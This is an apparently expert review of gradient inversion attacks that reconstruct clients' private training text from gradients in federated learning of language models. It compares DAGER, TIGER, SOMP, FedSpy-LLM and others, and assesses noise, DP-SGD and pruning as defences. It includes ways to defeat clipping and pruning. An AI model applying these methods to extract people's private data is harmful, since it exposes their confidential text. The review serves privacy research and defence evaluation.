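A language model assigns higher probability to common phrasing, but private text is often valuable because it contains something uncommon. For example, one client's batch of 16 sentences included one about a man who died in a plane crash on 29 March 1959 on the way to Bangui. FILM recovered the event but got the place and date wrong, returning a fluent sentence about a death in a plane crash on the way to "Guadalcanal, Puerto Rico, on April 6, 2015". Because FILM can use only tokens from the word list, it must have assembled the false details from pieces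 of text elsewhere in the batch.

When an attack targets a single sentence, it can't mix in text from others, but the language model can still omit details. In one test, FILM attacked a sentence about the 1907 World Series using a GPT-2 model that had not trained on client data. The recovered sentence was grammatical and named both teams, but lacked the year and a player's name and batting average.

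Gupta and colleagues also measured what share of the original named entities, such as people, organisations and places, each attack recovered perfectly. On single WikiText sentences, FILM recovered 25% and TAG 43%, even though FILM's ROUGE-2 score was almost three times TAG's. On Enron emails, the figures were 35% and 45%. TAG may have done better because it has no language model that could favour an ordinary word over a rare name. The evidence is thin, because each average covers only 20 samples and the results vary a lot. For batches of 16 Enron emails, FILM's average is 69% in one table of the paper and 40% in another. On WikiText, FILM recovered a larger share than TAG in all the larger batches.

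The choice of test sentences probably made FILM look better than it would on unusual text. Gupta and colleagues kept only sentences with a GPT-2 perplexity below 50, which removed those GPT-2 predicts least well.

LAMP is less exposed to this problem. Its moves only rearrange tokens that gradient matching has found, so GPT-2 cannot directly add a name or a date, but it can still favour the wrong order. GPT-2 would probably assign roughly equal probabilities to the two sentences about Mary and John, and *FedSpy-LLM* (Meerza, Wang and Liu, 2026) makes the same point with a similar pair. CoLA also contains sentences that linguists consider ungrammatical, and for some of those GPT-2 may push the search away from the true order.

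### Ordering words by the gradient

An attacker can avoid the bias by using the gradient to choose the order. GRAB does this without an outside language model. It goes through the positions one by one, tries every recovered token in each, and keeps the four versions with the smallest gradient distance. Feng and colleagues compared it with LAMP on single CoLA sentences, with frozen embeddings and dropout switched on. Without its correction for dropout, GRAB recovered about as many words as LAMP's cosine version (ROUGE-1 of 76.9 versus 75.9) but more adjacent word pairs (ROUGE-2 of 49.5 versus 36.4). With the correction, GRAB's ROUGE-2 was 64.3.

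So the gradient contains much of the word order, even though LAMP's moves could not find it without GPT-2. Feng and colleagues credit GRAB's systematic search, since LAMP tries its moves at random. Another likely reason is that GRAB decodes the dummy vectors first, then computes the distance using the embeddings of real tokens. This removes any adjustment for the wrong position, so the true order is no longer at a disadvantage. GRAB is also easier to transfer because it doesn't need a language model to help it. LAMP needs a version of GPT-2 that splits words exactly as BERT does, and its code does not support RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT.

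Meerza and colleagues also order tokens by gradient. They try each recovered token in the first position, compute the gradient of that one-token text, and keep the token whose gradient is closest in direction to the observed gradient. They then fill each later position the same way. A sentence of 12 tokens needs at most 78 such comparisons, but an early mistake stays in the text. Their theoretical argument is weak. To justify the method, they would have to show that the beginning of the true sentence aligns better with the full gradient than a misordered beginning does, but the inequality in their theorem compares the misordered beginning with the correct one.

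Models that predict the next word reveal order more directly. *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* (Shrikanth, Dambalkar et al., 2026) uses the gradient of the output table, which has one row per vocabulary token. Up to a sign, the gradient row for "monday" is the sum of the model's internal vectors for every piece of text that "monday" followed, minus a background term. The attacker can compute the internal vector for a guess such as "my sister starts treatment on". A vector that points in nearly the same direction as the row for "monday" is evidence that "monday" came next.

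Their beam search adds this gradient evidence to the log-probability from the language model, so the two can be tested separately. They attacked a gradient averaged over 128 film-review sentences from four clients, using Pythia-160M, a small open model. The full attack recovered 100 sentences exactly. Without the language model it recovered 48, and without the gradient evidence it recovered none.

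Shrikanth and colleagues also measure how often the attack produces false text. Before accepting a candidate, they check whether several of its tokens fit the observed gradient at the same scale. Every sentence they accepted in the film-review test was real. But on Enron emails, only 80% of accepted texts were exactly right at a maximum length of 64 tokens, and 67% at 96. A weaker version for GPT-2 accepted 57 sentences, of which 38 were exact. The check requires only three matching tokens, including one near the end, so a long text may pass with errors elsewhere.

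There is less evidence about individual names and numbers. *Stealing Training Data from Large Language Models in Decentralized Training* (2025) describes an attack on activations, the intermediate results that machines exchange when each holds part of a model. The attack was less successful with rare words such as "Bitcoin" and sometimes got named entities slightly wrong. In long strings such as phone numbers, it typically recovered more than 80% of the characters. If one digit of a ten-digit number is wrong and the attacker doesn't know which, there are 90 possible numbers, which the attacker could still try in turn.

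*Mitigating Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024) tests ReCIT, an attack that combines tokens from the gradient with personal details that the model has memorised. The share of details it recovered fell as the batch grew from 2 to 128, on all three datasets. This measure, like the named-entity score for FILM, counts only successes, so an attack that returned one correct phone number and nine invented ones would score the same as one that returned only the correct number.

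## Attacks that use the structure of attention gradients

Gradient matching searches for all the words of a batch at once, and every word affects every entry of the gradient. Since 2024, the strongest attacks on text have started from the gradient of one weight matrix in an attention layer. This gradient confines the layer's input vectors to a small part of the embedding space, so an attacker can test tokens one at a time and rule out most of the vocabulary. *DAGER* used this test to recover whole batches word for word. Three attacks from 2026 build on the same property, and two of them reintroduce continuous optimisation.

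### Why the gradient has low rank

Let Z be the matrix of vectors that enter an attention layer, with one row per token, and let W be the query weights. The layer computes its queries as Q = ZW. Let D hold the derivatives of the loss with respect to the queries, again with one row per token. The chain rule gives

∂L/∂W = ZᵀD

Each column of this gradient is a weighted sum of the n token vectors, with weights from one column of D. The gradient's rank, the number of linearly independent columns, is therefore at most n.

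The attacker needs the converse, that each token vector is a linear combination of the gradient's columns. This holds if D has rank n, meaning that no token's row of derivatives is a linear combination of the other rows. Then there is a matrix D⁺ such that DD⁺ = I, and multiplying the gradient by D⁺ gives Zᵀ. The attacker doesn't know D⁺, but its existence proves that the token vectors lie in the gradient's column space.

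Suppose embeddings have only three numbers, and the private tokens are (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). Two columns of the gradient might be (2, −1, 1) and (1, 3, 4). In both, the third number is the sum of the first two, as it is in every mixture of the two private tokens. The attacker can discard any token in the vocabulary that breaks this rule, such as (1, 2, 0).

In BERT-base, an embedding has 768 numbers. If the client trains on 50 tokens, the query gradient is a 768 by 768 matrix with a rank of at most 50, so the private vectors lie in a subspace of 50 dimensions out of 768. On average, a random vector has 50/768, or 6.5%, of its squared length inside such a subspace, so its distance from the subspace is about 97% of its length, while a token from the batch is at distance zero. Real embeddings are not random, so wrong tokens will often be somewhat closer, but the gap is still wide. With 700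 tokens, a random vector's distance would be about 30% of its length. With 768 independent tokens, the subspace fills the whole space and every vector is at distance zero.

The condition on D fails for tokens that cannot affect the loss through their queries. In next-word prediction, the last token is only a target, so it does not appear in these gradients. The first token of a decoder's input attends only to itself whatever its query is, so its row of D is zero. The gradients of the key and value matrices have the same form but do include the first token.

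An earlier attack solved for the vectors directly. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *APRIL*, combined the gradients of the query, key and value weights, here written G with a subscript:

ZᵀE = G_Q W_Qᵀ + G_K W_Kᵀ + G_V W_Vᵀ

Here E is the derivative of the loss with respect to Z. The attacker knows every term on the right-hand side. If the model learns its position embeddings, their gradient for a single example is E, which leaves only Z unknown. For 50 tokens in BERT's dimensions, this gives 589,824 linear equations for 38,400 unknowns.

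Lu and colleagues recovered single images almost perfectly this way from vision transformers, which treat patches of an image as tokens. But the attack works only if the position embeddings feed straight into attention, without the normalisation and bypass connection of standard designs. On batches, it produced a single unrecognisable image.

### DAGER's membership test

DAGER does not need E. It computes the vector that each vocabulary token would produce at each position and measures that vector's distance to the subspace of the first layer's gradient. It keeps the tokens whose distance is below a small threshold, which allows for rounding errors. A 50-token sentence on BERT requires about 1.5 million projections, one for each candidate vector. The last position at which any token passes gives the length of the longest sentence.

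The first test can let wrong tokens through. In a batch of 32 sentences with 391 tokens, it reduced GPT-2's roughly 50,000 possible opening tokens to fewer than 300, when there were only 32 sentences. Position embeddings may explain some of the extras. Suppose "the" occurs at positions 1 and 3 in different sentences, and "dog" occurs at position 3. Ignoring normalisation, the vector for "dog" at position 1 is then a mixture of three vectors in the batch:

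(dog + p₃) − (the + p₃) + (the + p₁) = dog + p₁

So "dog" also passes as an opening word. A second test, on the second attention layer, left exactly the 32 true openings.

The second layer also reveals the word order. Its inputs have already been through one round of attention, so each depends on the surrounding words as well as its own token. In a decoder such as GPT-2, the vector at position 3 depends only on the first three tokens. The attacker can therefore test "my sister starts" without knowing how the sentence ends, discard "my sister monday", and extend only the beginnings that pass.

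In an encoder such as BERT, every vector depends on the whole sentence, so the attacker has to guess every token before testing any. With eight sentences of ten tokens and eight candidates at each position, attacking a decoder takes about 64 tests per position, or fewer than 640 in total. For an encoder, there are 8¹⁰ possible sentences, more than a billion. DAGER shortens the search by locating the end-of-sentence markers and recovering the shortest sentences first, but it still stops after at most 10 million tries. A batch with one sentence needs no search, because each position has only one candidate.

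*DAGER* compares the three attacks on CoLA. Each cell gives ROUGE-1 followed by ROUGE-2.

| Model and batch size | TAG | LAMP | DAGER |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 1 | 7.0 / 0.5 | 73.3 / 43.3 | 100 / 100 |
| GPT-2, 8 | 5.3 / 0.4 | 8.9 / 1.9 | 100 / 100 |
| BERT, 1 | 78.9 / 10.3 | 89.6 / 51.9 | 100 / 100 |
| BERT, 2 | 68.9 / 7.7 | 77.8 / 31.5 | 100 / 100 |
| BERT, 4 | 56.3 / 6.8 | 66.2 / 21.8 | 94.0 / 89.9 |
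| BERT, 8 | 45.9 / 3.9 | 52.9 / 13.1 | 67.8 / 48.8 |

The BERT rows are the fairer comparison because TAG and LAMP ran with settings chosen for BERT-type models. Even in those rows, DAGER's ROUGE-2 at batch size 8 was nearly four times LAMP's.

On decoders, DAGER is limited mainly by the number of tokens, which is why 64 film reviews were too many for GPT-2. Sixty-four CoLA sentences are short enough to fit within GPT-2's 768 dimensions, and DAGER recovered them perfectly. On Llama-2 7B, which has 4,096 dimensions, it scored at least 97.8 on both measures with 128 sentences from any of the three collections. It also recovered 512-token legal texts perfectly from GPT-2, one at a time, while LAMP had a ROUGE-1 of 10.1.

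Fine-tuning barely affects the test, because it changes the size of the derivatives in D but not the space that the tokens span. DAGER's ROUGE-1 on batches of 32 reviews fell only from 98.0 to 96.4 after two epochs, while TAG lost about half its score under similar training.

DAGER assumes that the attacker knows the vocabulary, that there are fewer tokens than dimensions, and that D has full rank. It needs no labels, sentence lengths or embedding gradients. Its speed depends on the type of model. On GPT-2, DAGER took 3.5 hours for 100 batches of eight film reviews, TAG 9.7 and LAMP 67.4. On BERT, the same job took DAGER 195 hours, TAG 11.2 and LAMP 83.1.

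### TIGER: minimising the distance to the subspace

DAGER uses the distance only to accept or reject a candidate. TIGER, an attack introduced by Kalikman and colleagues in June 2026, minimises it instead. TIGER starts from dummy embeddings, runs them through the first 15 layers, scales each resulting vector to length one, and adds up the squared distances to the subspaces of those layers. The scaling stops the search from reducing the distance by shrinking every vector to zero.

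The subspaces stay fixed during the search, so TIGER, unlike DLG and TAG, does not have to differentiate through a gradient calculation. On decoders, it recovers one token at a time from left to right. On encoders, it adjusts the whole batch together.

Minimising this distance alone can fail on batches, because if all four dummy sentences become copies of one private sentence, every vector lies in the right subspace and the distance is zero. For encoders, TIGER therefore adds a second term that measures how far the directions of the subspace are from the space spanned by the dummy vectors. Four copies of one sentence cannot cover the directions that belong to the other three private sentences. Without this term, ROUGE-1 on batches of four fell from 72.2 to 41.4, and none of the ten attacks returned four different sentences.

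Kalikman and colleagues tested the encoder attack on EmbeddingGemma-300M, using 16-token passages from Wikipedia. Each cell gives ROUGE-1 followed by ROUGE-L.

| Passages per batch | LAMP | TIGER |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.8 / 9.8 | 90.8 / 86.7 |
| 2 | 15.2 / 12.6 | 87.8 / 75.9 |
| 4 | 16.0 / 12.2 | 80.9 / 66.6 |
| 8 | 18.5 / 15.2 | 71.0 / 56.7 |
| 16 | 23.3 / 17.4 | 60.3 / 50.7 |

TIGER's lead is large, but LAMP's scores are surprisingly low for an attack that reached 89.6 on single sentences with BERT. Kalikman and colleagues tuned LAMP on searches that started near the true embeddings, and those settings may work poorly from a random start. Each score is also based on only ten batches.

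TIGER's experiments on EmbeddingGemma do not include DAGER. This encoder adds position information by rotating the queries and keys after the weights have produced them, so the vectors entering the first layer contain no positions. DAGER's membership test would therefore return an unordered set of tokens, and the tokens of two 16-token passages can be arranged in about 10³⁵ ways. Llama-2 handles positions similarly, but it is a decoder, so DAGER can find the order by testing possible beginnings of the text. Whether TIGER outperforms DAGER on an encoder like BERT, where DAGER recovers single sentences perfectly, remains untested.

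On the decoder Gemma-3-4B, TIGER's ROUGE-1 score was about 99 for batches of up to four passages and 92.2 for eight. DAGER's fell from 93.7 to 85.8 over the same range. The difference is modest on exact gradients and much larger on noisy or low-precision ones.

TIGER assumes that the attacker knows the batch size and the length of every sentence, whereas DAGER infers both. It also loses word order in long texts on encoders. For a single 256-token passage, ROUGE-1 was 64.5 but ROUGE-L was only 26.5. Like DAGER, it stops working once the tokens fill the embedding space.

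### SOMP: separating sentences in an averaged gradient

*SOMP*, from March 2026, first narrows the vocabulary using the parts of the gradient that belong to different attention heads (components of a layer that compute attention separately). It then builds candidate sentences using a beam search with a language-model score. Because a batch gradient is the average of its sentences' gradients, *SOMP* can use it to decide which candidates were in the batch.

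In the last stage, the attack computes a gradient for every candidate and looks for a small set whose weighted sum reproduces the observed gradient. It uses orthogonal matching pursuit, which picks the candidate whose gradient best aligns with the observed one, fits its weight, subtracts its contribution, and repeats on what is left, refitting all the weights each time. With 50 candidates and a batch of four, there are 230,300 possible sets, but the procedure needs only four rounds of at most 50 comparisons.

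The attacker doesn't know the candidates' labels, so SOMP gives them all the same one. With two classes, this does very little harm. A wrong label reverses the direction of a sentence's gradient and changes its length, but SOMP ignores the sign of the alignment and can fit a negative weight.

The largest gains were on IMDB film reviews, cut off at 512 tokens. These are ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 on GPT-J-6B:

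| Reviews per batch | DAGER | SOMP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.2 / 94.3 | 99.5 / 96.5 |
| 2 | 93.2 / 72.0 | 98.3 / 93.6 |
| 4 | 88.5 / 58.4 | 94.4 / 89.3 |
| 8 | 69.3 / 39.2 | 88.4 / 73.5 |

SOMP and DAGER performed similarly on short sentences, though DAGER did slightly better on GPT-2 with four CoLA sentences. SOMP was slower on small batches of short text, but with 16 long reviews on GPT-2, its fastest setting took 672 seconds per batch, compared with 1,127 for DAGER.

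The DAGER scores come from a re-implementation, and some are hard to reconcile with the original results. Eight reviews of 512 tokens would be 4,096 tokens, over five times GPT-2's 768 dimensions. The test should fail there by DAGER's own analysis, yet the re-implementation reached a ROUGE-1 of 68.2 on GPT-2. The reviews may have been much shorter than the limit, or the code may differ from the original. The paper also labels many of the same numbers ROUGE-L in one table and ROUGE-2 in another.

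SOMP assumes a known batch size and can only select sentences that its beam search has produced. If the first stage drops a word, the last stage cannot restore it. The score therefore depends heavily on the width of the beam. On batches of eight reviews, it rose from 37.1 when keeping 2 candidates to 79.3 when keeping 12.

### FedSpy-LLM: gradient matching with a subspace penalty

In April 2026, Meerza and colleagues kept full gradient matching and used the subspace to guide it. Their attack, FedSpy-LLM, minimises a layer-weighted cosine distance between gradients plus the distance from each dummy embedding to the subspace of the first query gradient. It then orders the recovered tokens by comparing gradients. The attack targets larger batches and clients that share gradients for only a small set of added weights.

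It assumes that the attacker sees each client's gradient separately. These are the results on CoLA, as ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2:

| Model and batch size | DAGER | FedSpy-LLM |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, 1 | 99.6 / 99.3 | 94.5 / 93.9 |
| BERT, 8 | 63.6 / 44.3 | 79.8 / 71.9 |
| BERT, 16 | 40.9 / 22.3 | 66.6 / 54.7 |
| BERT, 64 | 2.1 / 0.0 | 34.1 / 30.6 |
| GPT-2, 16 | 100 / 100 | 93.2 / 76.6 |
| GPT-2, 64 | 86.3 / 71.6 | 47.7 / 42.8 |
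| GPT-2, 128 | 24.2 / 11.3 | 33.3 / 28.5 |

On BERT, FedSpy-LLM outperforms DAGER at larger batch sizes, which fits the steep rise in the number of sentences DAGER has to try as the batch grows. Meerza and colleagues write that the same is true on GPT-2, but on CoLA it holds only at a batch size of 128. DAGER's lead on GPT-2 is probably larger than the table suggests, because the original DAGER study reported perfect recovery at a batch size of 64.

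The ROUGE-L scores for these attacks may understate how much text they recover. For 16 CoLA sentences on GPT-2, DAGER has perfect ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 scores but a ROUGE-L of 63.7. This could happen if the scoring joined the batch into one text and the sentences came back in a different order, which wouldn't hinder an attacker.

### What gradient matching can still do

When a batch has more independent tokens than the embedding has dimensions, a membership test accepts every token in the vocabulary. Gradient matching is still possible because the values in this gradient and those of later layers depend on the text. On GPT-2 with 128 film reviews, FedSpy-LLM had a ROUGE-1 of 27.8 and DAGER scored zero. Some of that overlap will be common words that any guess would contain, but FedSpy-LLM's ROUGE-2 of 11.9 suggests that it also recovered some phrases.

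The subspace also doesn't reveal how often a sentence occurs in a client's batch. If a sentence occurs twice, the token vectors span the same space as if it occurred once, although its contribution to the gradient doubles. The label affects the derivatives in D but not the vectors in Z, so an attacker who has recovered a patient's note with DAGER has to use the gradient's values to find out which diagnosis the client attached to it.

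Gradient matching can also search for unknown parts of the client's computation, as GRAB does with dropout. If dropout sets some embedding values to zero, the vectors entering the first layer differ from those in the attacker's table, and a true token can fail a strict membership test.

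## Noise, clipping and pruning: how recovery degrades

Most of the scores so far come from attacks on exact gradients. Before sending its gradient, a client can add random noise, round the numbers or set some of them to zero (pruning). All three make the gradient less exact but also worse for training, so a defence is only useful if it hides the text while the model still learns.

### The first tests, on images

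Zhu and colleagues tried all three defences against DLG in 2019. They measured how much each one reduced accuracy on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, and counted a defence as successful if the recovered pictures were unrecognisable.

| Change to the gradient | Model accuracy | Stopped DLG? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.3% | No |
| Gaussian noise, variance 0.0001 | 75.6% | No |
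| Gaussian noise, variance 0.001 | 73.3% | No |
| Gaussian noise, variance 0.01 | 45.3% | Yes |
| Gaussian noise, variance 0.1 | 1% or less | Yes |
| 16-bit floating-point numbers | 76.1% | No |
| 8-bit integers | 53.7% | Yes |

Laplacian noise gave almost the same results. Noise stopped the attack only at a level that lowered accuracy by 31 points, and coarse rounding lowered it by 23.

Pruning, which sets the smallest entries of the gradient to zero, looked like a much better defence. Zhu and colleagues found that pruning up to 10% of the entries barely affected DLG, pruning 20% left obvious flaws in the recovered pictures, and pruning more made them unrecognisable. Engineers had already pruned more than 99% of a gradient to save bandwidth, without losing accuracy. They used error compensation, in which a client saves what it left out and adds it to later gradients. Zhu and colleagues concluded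 that pruning was the most effective defence that left the training setup unchanged.

### Noise on a language model

Balunović and colleagues ran the corresponding test on text. They added Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every entry of the gradient of a single CoLA sentence on BERT-base. To measure the cost, they fine-tuned the model for two epochs with the same noise and computed its Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC:

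MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

Here TP and TN are the numbers of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences that the model classifies correctly. FP is the number of ungrammatical sentences it labels grammatical, and FN is the number of grammatical sentences it labels ungrammatical. An MCC of 1 means every classification is correct, and 0 means the model does no better than chance. The measure suits CoLA because about 70% of its sentences are grammatical, so a model that labels every sentence grammatical is right about 70% of the time but gets an MCC of 0.

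Suppose a test has 70 grammatical and 30 ungrammatical sentences. A model that classifies 62 of the grammatical and 20 of the ungrammatical sentences correctly has a Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) of 0.56, about the same as BERT-base without noise. A model that gets 59 and 15 right has an MCC of 0.36, about the same as BERT-base under the heaviest noise tested.

Each cell gives ROUGE-1 followed by ROUGE-2.

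| σ | MCC | DLG | TAG | LAMP, l2 plus l1 | LAMP, cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.557 | 59.3 / 7.7 | 78.9 / 10.2 | 87.5 / 47.5 | 89.6 / 51.9 |
| 0.001 | 0.551 | 60.0 / 7.2 | 70.7 / 6.0 | 79.2 / 32.8 | 81.2 / 42.7 |
| 0.002 | 0.526 | 61.3 / 7.5 | 67.1 / 8.4 | 74.3 / 31.0 | 70.6 / 29.5 |
| 0.005 | 0.464 | 58.8 / 8.0 | 64.1 / 6.5 | 73.5 / 29.7 | 43.3 / 9.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.364 | 56.4 / 6.3 | 59.6 / 6.5 | 69.6 / 29.4 | 27.7 / 2.0 |

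None of these noise levels protected the text while keeping the model's performance acceptable. At σ = 0.01, the model had lost a third of its MCC, yet LAMP with l2 plus l1 still recovered about 70% of the words. Testing only LAMP's cosine version would have made this much noise look effective.

Noise with a σ of 0.01 has a variance of 0.0001, the mildest level in the image tests, where it lowered accuracy by less than one point. Language models seem to tolerate much less noise. Feng and colleagues suggest this is because a pretrained model's gradients on a new task tend to be small.

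### Why so much text survives

Across BERT's 110 million weights, noise with a σ of 0.01 forms a very large vector, with a length of about 105 (0.01 × √110,000,000), but most of it does not interfere with the search for the training text.

For a nine-token sentence, the attacker adjusts 6,912 numbers, so close to the true sentence the dummy gradient can move in at most 6,912 independent directions. The part of the noise in those directions has a length of about 0.01 × √6,912, or 0.83. The rest of the noise adds nearly the same amount to the squared l2 distance whatever the dummy data is. The attacker is in effect fitting a few thousand unknowns to 110 million noisy measurements, so much of the noise averages out.

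This calculation applies only when the search is already near the answer, and DLG's search often doesn't get there, with or without noise. That may be why DLG lost only three points between no noise and the highest noise level.

### How noise changes the choice of distance

TAG's lead over DLG in ROUGE-1 shrinks as noise increases, from 19.6 points without noise to 10.7, 5.8, 5.3 and finally 3.2. DLG's score rose by two points between no noise and σ = 0.002, although noise should not help an attacker, so differences of two or three points mean little here. The final gap could therefore be chance, but the overall decline in TAG's lead is too large to dismiss in this way.

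Balunović and colleagues do not explain it, but the l1 term offers a likely reason. Its pull depends only on the sign of the residual, and with noise the sign of a tiny residual is close to random. If the dummy gradient and the true one differ by d in some entry, the average pull over many such entries is

2Φ(d/σ) − 1 ≈ 0.8 d/σ when d is much smaller than σ

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. At σ = 0.01, a difference of 0.1 still gets the full pull of 1, but a difference of 0.001 gets only 0.08. The pull on small differences is now proportional to their size, as it is under l2. So noise removes most of what the l1 term added, and TAG behaves more like DLG.

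Gaussian noise also makes squared l2 the better choice in theory, by the earlier Bayesian argument. But that argument is about which input has the smallest distance, and has little bearing on searches that get stuck before reaching it.

Cosine distance did best on exact gradients of single sentences but worst under heavy noise. LAMP's cosine version lost 62 points of ROUGE-1 by σ = 0.01, while the l2 plus l1 version lost 18. This is plausibly because LAMP weights every layer's cosine equally, even where the true gradient is much weaker than the noise and the observed direction is mostly random. Under l2 and l1, a small dummy gradient in a layer can change the distance there only slightly, so that layer's noise has less influence on the search.

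The published tests don't combine noise with a fine-tuned model. Of the three distance measures, only cosine distance worked well after fine-tuning, so an attacker facing noise late in training may have no good option among them.

### From noise to a formal guarantee

The noise in these tests is ad hoc. It stops only some attacks, and nobody can predict whether it would stop a better one. DP-SGD, by contrast, limits what any attacker can learn. It processes a batch as follows.

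1. Compute a separate gradient for each example.
2. Shorten any gradient longer than a fixed limit C to length C, keeping its direction. This is clipping. With C = 1, the gradient (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8).
3. Add up the clipped gradients, then add Gaussian noise with standard deviation zC to every entry. The number z is the noise multiplier.
4. Divide by the batch size B.

The noise in each entry of the result has a standard deviation of

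σ = zC/B

Balunović and colleagues did not clip gradients, and they note that clipping would turn their defence into DP-SGD. Without clipping, there is no limit on how much one sentence can change the gradient, so no fixed amount of noise guarantees differential privacy.

If the gradients had been clipped to length 1, the heaviest noise tested would have had a multiplier of 0.01 for a batch of one. Suppose an attacker wants to know whether the client trained on a particular sentence. With clipping length C and noise multiplier z, the sentence can shift the clipped gradient by up to C in one direction, and the noise in that direction has a standard deviation of zC. The two possibilities are then up to 1/z = 100 standard deviations apart, and at that distance the attacker would almost never be wrong. With a multiplier of 1, they would be at most one standard deviation apart, and an attacker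 with no prior reason to favour either would be right at most 69% of the time, even with the best test.

Privacy researchers express the guarantee with two numbers, epsilon (ε) and delta (δ). Let M be the randomised training procedure. For any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one example, and any set S of possible outputs,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

A small ε means that adding or removing one person's sentence hardly changes the odds of anything an observer might see. The small number δ allows for rare failures of this guarantee. With δ at 0.00001, a single noisy gradient needs a noise multiplier of about 3.7 for an ε of 1, and about 0.6 for an ε of 8. At a multiplier of 0.01, ε is about 5,400, so the bound gives no useful protection because it lets the odds change by a factor of e^ε, a number with more than 2,300 digits.

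Feng and colleagues did clip gradients when they fine-tuned BERT on CoLA's 8,551 training sentences for two epochs. They computed ε for the whole run, again with δ at 0.00001.

| Noise level | MCC | ε |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 | No guarantee |
| 0.001 | 0.74 | 11 billion |
| 0.002 | 0.68 | 2.75 billion |
| 0.005 | 0.60 | 438 million |
| 0.01 | 0.51 | 108 million |
| 0.02 | 0.45 | 25.5 million |
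| 0.05 | 0.25 | 2.37 million |

Their model has a higher MCC without noise than the one in the LAMP tests, so scores can be compared only within each study. The values of ε are enormous because the leakage adds up over many steps. If the noise level is the multiplier, each gradient at 0.01 adds roughly 1/(2 × 0.01²) = 5,000. Two epochs with one sentence per step take 17,102 steps, which gives about 86 million, close to the reported figure. Even with enough noise to ruin the model, ε was far too large for a useful privacy guarantee.

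Clipping also changes the length of the gradient, which would distort the comparison in an attack based on l2 or l1 distance. According to Feng and colleagues, an attacker can detect this by running made-up text through the model and comparing the length of the resulting gradient with that of the client's. GRAB then rescales its dummy gradients to match. With this rescaling, it recovered much of the text at almost every noise level. At a noise level of 0.05, it did better without its dropout correction, because the noise was strong enough to disrupt the search for switched-off units.

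*Mitigating Gradient Inversion Risks in Language Models via Token Obfuscation* used the same noise level of 0.05 and found that its effect on accuracy varied greatly between models. On SST-2 film reviews, one version of BERT-base fell from 92% accuracy to 56%, while one version of BERT-large fell only from 91% to 88%. A single model's results are therefore a poor guide to how much a given amount of noise will reduce accuracy.

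All these attacks and most of the calculations concern very small batches, which are the hardest case for DP-SGD. Because σ = zC/B, a client that averages 1,000 sentences and clips to length 1 can use a noise multiplier z of 1 and add noise with a σ of only 0.001. In the LAMP tests, that much noise lowered MCC by 0.006. Clipping would lower it further, and ε would still grow with every step. Few phone users type 1,000 sentences between rounds, but a hospital might have that many.

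The protection also depends on who adds the noise. Noise that the server adds after averaging the gradients protects the training data from people who later obtain the model, but not from the server itself, which has already seen each client's gradient unless secure aggregation hides it. To protect against an honest-but-curious server, each client has to add its own noise, and then B is the size of that client's batch.

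Gupta and colleagues tested both DP-SGD and pruning against FILM and found that both defences caused a substantial loss of model quality.

### Pruning on text

Pruning was a much weaker defense for text than it had been for images. Balunović and colleagues set a share of the gradient's entries to zero and attacked single CoLA sentences. Their scores without pruning match those of LAMP's cosine version.

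| Entries set to zero | MCC | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.557 | 89.6 | 51.9 |
| 75% | 0.557 | 79.4 | 34.5 |
| 90% | 0.534 | 61.9 | 20.1 |
| 95% | 0.515 | 39.0 | 5.8 |
| 99% | 0.371 | 24.7 | 0.0 |

When the client pruned three-quarters of the gradient, the model performed as well as before and LAMP still recovered most of the words. On images, DLG failed once the client pruned more than a fifth. At 99% pruning, LAMP recovered no adjacent word pairs, but the model's MCC fell by a third. The best compromise for the client seems to be 95%, where ROUGE-2 drops to 5.8 and MCC drops by 0.042.

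The two tests may not have removed the same entries. Zhu and colleagues removed the smallest ones. Balunović and colleagues write only that they zeroed a percentage of the elements, but *Mitigating Gradient Inversion Risks in Language Models via Token Obfuscation* describes their method as random pruning. If so, their method distorts the gradient far more than removing the smallest entries does. Removing 75% of the entries at random leaves about a quarter of the squared length, so the pruned gradient has a cosine similarity of about 0.5 with the original. By contrast, if a gradient has one entry of 1.0 and 100 entries of 0.01, removing all the small entries leaves a cosine similarity of 0.995.

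So the choice of entries doesn't explain why text was easier to recover. A more likely reason is that an approximate embedding can still decode to exactly the right word, while similar errors would ruin a picture. LAMP is also a stronger attack than DLG.

### An attacker who notices the zeros

An attacker can copy the client's zeros into the dummy gradient, which has the same effect as comparing only the remaining entries, as Wu and colleagues did with TAG. Feng and colleagues tested this with GRAB, in the more realistic setting with dropout on and frozen embeddings. These are ROUGE-1 scores for single CoLA sentences:

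| Entries set to zero | MCC | DLG | TAG | LAMP, cosine | LAMP, l2 plus l1 | GRAB, zeros ignored | GRAB, zeros copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.72 | 1.1 | 0.2 | 27.9 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 89.2 |
| 90% | 0.67 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 7.9 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 89.4 |
| 95% | 0.61 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 87.6 |
| 99% | 0.45 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 85.9 |

Copying the zeros makes the difference between almost nothing and almost everything. At 99%, GRAB also recovered 60% of the adjacent word pairs.

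When the client removes 75% of the gradient's entries at random, l2 and l1 fail completely without this step because a dummy gradient of zero gives a smaller distance than the correct sentence does. If the attacker's dummy data is exactly the private sentence, the residual consists of all the removed entries, about 75% of the squared length of the true gradient. With a dummy gradient of zero, the residual is only the entries the client kept, about 25%. The same percentages hold for l1. Shrinking the dummy gradient does not reduce cosine distance, which probably explains why LAMP's cosine version still recovered something at 75%.

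Copying the zeros removes this problem, and the entries the client kept still contain plenty of information. With frozen embeddings, the gradient of BERT-base has about 86 million entries. Keeping 1% leaves about 860,000, more than 100 times the number of unknowns in a nine-token sentence. The low scores of DLG, TAG and LAMP here show how an attack performs when it ignores the zeros, and are not evidence that pruning removed the text from the gradient.

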